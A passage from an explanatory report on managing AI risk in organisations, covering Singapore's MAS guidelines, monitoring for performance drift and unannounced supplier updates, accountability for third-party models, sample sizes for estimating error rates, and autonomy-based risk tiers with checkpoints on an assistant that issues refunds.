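Singapore is introducing its version of this process in stages. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls throughout an application's life from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A consortium of 24 firms had already published a handbook in March 2026 to help put such rules into practice. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists subjects the handbook covers,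 including materiality assessments, proportionate controls, and reviews before and after deployment.

### Monitoring and reassessment

An approval depends on evidence that goes out of date. In one of the JFSC's scenarios, a firm's fraud detection model works well at first, then gets worse as criminals change their methods. The firm notices only after a major fraud. The JFSC suggests tracking missed frauds and false alarms, setting thresholds for a review, and increasing human checks when performance drops.

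How quickly an organisation notices a problem depends on how many outputs it checks. A hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year produces about 2,000 a week. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, staff who audit 20 summaries a week will go from finding about one error every five weeks to about three in the same period, which could easily be chance. Staff who audit 200 will go from finding about two errors a week to six and should notice within a few weeks. Over a year at the higher rate, the expected number of harmful cases would rise from ten to 30, so the larger audit may well be worth the staff time.

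Some changes require new tests, while others also require a new look at the tier.

| What changes | Impact tier | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops | Usually the same | Find the cause and retest |
| The supplier updates the model | Usually the same | Retest before relying on it |
| A new group starts using the application | Reassess, especially if they are more vulnerable | Test with cases typical of that group |
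| The number of uses grows tenfold | Reassess, since a failure can reach more people | Retest if the original limit is now too loose |
| The application gets permission to act | Reassess | Test the actions as well as the text |

OSFI would also have firms review a model's risk rating after its performance drops. The rating covers the model's vulnerabilities as well as the impact of failure, so a less reliable model could get a higher risk rating. If the tier were based only on impact, the organisation would respond to the drop with more checks or a pause and keep the tier the same.

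A firm should link these changes to events that are hard to overlook. For instance, the IT department could refuse to give an application new permissions until someone has updated its entry in the register. An annual review alone could leave an assistant with new permissions in its old tier for 11 months.

### When the supplier updates the model

Deployers may not hear about an update to their model. Bajaj describes developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in a different style, although nobody had announced an update. Forum posts brought the change to light about a week after it began. Ordinary monitoring of error messages and response times would not have caught it, because the model was still answering normally.

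The best protection is a contract that lets the deployer stay on a fixed version for a time and requires notice before that version ends. The deployer can then run the old and new versions on the same records. If the old one makes errors in 1% of summaries and the new one in 2%, a test of 3,000 records should show a clear difference, with about 30 errors and 60. A test of 300 should produce only about three and six, too few to distinguish the versions reliably. The wording will differ in nearly every summary, so reviewers should compare facts such as drugs, doses and allergies.

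The tier determines how much of this is worth doing. A café can accept the update and read its next few adverts more carefully. A hospital should complete its tests before switching, unless a security flaw in the old version makes waiting more dangerous.

If the supplier won't offer fixed versions, the hospital can test the tool on a smaller set of important cases every day and stop using it if the results change sharply. This wouldn't detect a small increase in rare errors, so the hospital would have to assume a higher error rate than its last full test showed and decide whether the tool is still acceptable at that rate.

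### When the deployer cannot inspect the model

A deployer may have to answer for a model it can't inspect. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's new guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. Canadian firms must give an externally developed model its own risk rating.

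A deployer can judge the consequences of a failure and estimate the error rate without understanding the software. The 3/n calculation requires only inputs, outputs and someone who can recognise a mistake.

Outside testing is less likely to catch failures that only unusual inputs trigger. The deployer may also be unable to rule out that the model saw the test cases in training, though the model is less likely to have seen new cases that have never appeared online.

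A cautious deployer relies on results it can verify. Suppose a vendor reports an error rate of 0.1%, and the hospital finds no errors in 300 tests of its own. In the earlier calculation, the vendor's rate implies one harmful case a year. The hospital's tests rule out only rates above about 1%, which would imply ten cases a year. The vendor may be right, but the hospital should plan for ten until it has run more tests or seen convincing evidence for the vendor's figure.

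If neither is possible, the hospital can rely on the tool less. It could require doctors to check the allergy list in the original record before prescribing, so that an omission in the summary doesn't affect what they prescribe. If no such check is practical and the tier is high, the hospital should not use the tool. Poor access to evidence is never a reason to choose a lower tier.

The JFSC also suggests that firms examine a supplier's security and testing, obtain a right to information about incidents, and plan for the service to become unavailable. In one of its scenarios, a tool that reads new customers' documents goes offline, but the firm continues to accept customers without the warnings the tool would have raised. Staff could instead have paused applications or reviewed them by hand, neither of which requires knowing how the model works.

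### When an assistant gains the power to act

Suppose a retailer's assistant drafts replies about refunds, and a later update lets it issue refunds itself. The model and the stated purpose may be the same, but an error that an employee would have caught can now cause a wrong payment.

Otten and colleagues classify applications like this by autonomy as well as impact. Their four levels of autonomy resemble those that engineers use for self-driving cars. The right-hand column shows how the levels apply to the retailer.

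| Level | Who is in charge | The refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Assisted | A person | Improves the wording of an employee's reply |
| 1. Guided | A person | Proposes a refund, which an employee approves or rejects |
| 2. Supervised | The AI, with a person monitoring | Pays refunds while an employee watches and can intervene |
| 3. Fully automated | The AI | Pays refunds without anyone watching |

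They combine these levels with low, medium or high impact to get four levels of risk, and suggest controls for each:

- Minimal risk applies when autonomy and impact are both low. Ordinary quality management is enough, as long as a person checks that the output is plausible.
- Low risk applies to moderate autonomy or limited impact, and calls for continuous monitoring.
- Medium risk typically involves medium to high autonomy and moderate to high impact. The organisation should validate the application before deployment and have a person confirm its outputs.
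- High risk applies when a highly autonomous application influences critical matters. It requires comprehensive validation, a fallback, and technical safeguards that let a person intervene at any time.

One of their two examples is a tool that checks engineers' written requirements and proposes improvements. An engineer has to approve each change, so its autonomy is level 1. Its impact is medium because a bad requirement can affect later design work. Together, these ratings make the tool low risk. Otten and colleagues expect the engineer to detect any problem immediately. That seems optimistic, since a well-written proposal could drop an important condition without looking wrong. Kaganovich and Chuvakin warn that people tend to approve convincing output without much thought.

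The second example is a system that decides whether a law applies to a situation described by someone with little legal knowledge. A person reads the answer and could ignore it, but Otten and colleagues still put the system at level 3 because that person can't tell whether it is right. Combined with high impact, that level makes the system high risk. Kaganovich and Chuvakin likewise consider a system effectively autonomous if the reviewer lacks the competence or time to assess its output.

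The same reasoning applies to the hospital's tool, because a doctor who reads only the summary can't notice that an allergy is missing from it. The tool is therefore far more autonomous in what it omits than its place in the hospital's workflow suggests.

Autonomy also changes the expected number of harmful cases. If the hospital removed the staff check altogether, the share of errors not caught would rise from 20% to 100%, and the ten harmful cases would become 50:

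100,000 × 1% × 100% × 5% = 50

Even that may be too low if the tool can also order drugs, because it could then make new kinds of mistakes, such as ordering the right drug for the wrong patient. The hospital would need new tests for these errors, since its old ones covered only the text of the summaries.

Otten and colleagues designed their matrix for engineering work and say that it still needs validation. It is most useful for showing a team that a new permission can change an application's risk even if the model stays the same. It is less useful for deciding how much testing to do, because moving up one level of autonomy can add very different amounts of risk. For example, permission to refund £5 and permission to refund £5,000 are both level 3 if nobody is watching.

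Limits on what the assistant can do help with this. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper that MAS published in July with banks and technology firms. The white paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record what an agent intends to do before it acts, to keep it within its mandate and risk limits. Firms have tried the approach in areas including payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs, according to Tan.

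The retailer could use a checkpoint to block any refund above £50 or without a matching order. If the assistant handles 50,000 requests a year and wrongly pays 1% of them, the retailer would lose at most £25,000 a year. A daily cap on total refunds would also limit losses if a fraudster found a trick that worked every time. But the checkpoint wouldn't stop a £40 refund that meets every condition and still goes to the wrong customer, or help a customer whose valid claim the assistant refuses.

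The retailer can gather evidence on such errors before it gives up human approval. While the assistant is at level 1, employees approve or reject each refund it proposes, which tests it on real cases. A second person should also check the proposals, because approvals from an employee who never rejects anything would prove very little. If the second person confirms that 3,000 independent proposals in a row were correct, the error rate is probably below 0.1% for requests like those. The retailer could then let the assistant pay small refunds by itself and continue to require approval for larger ones.
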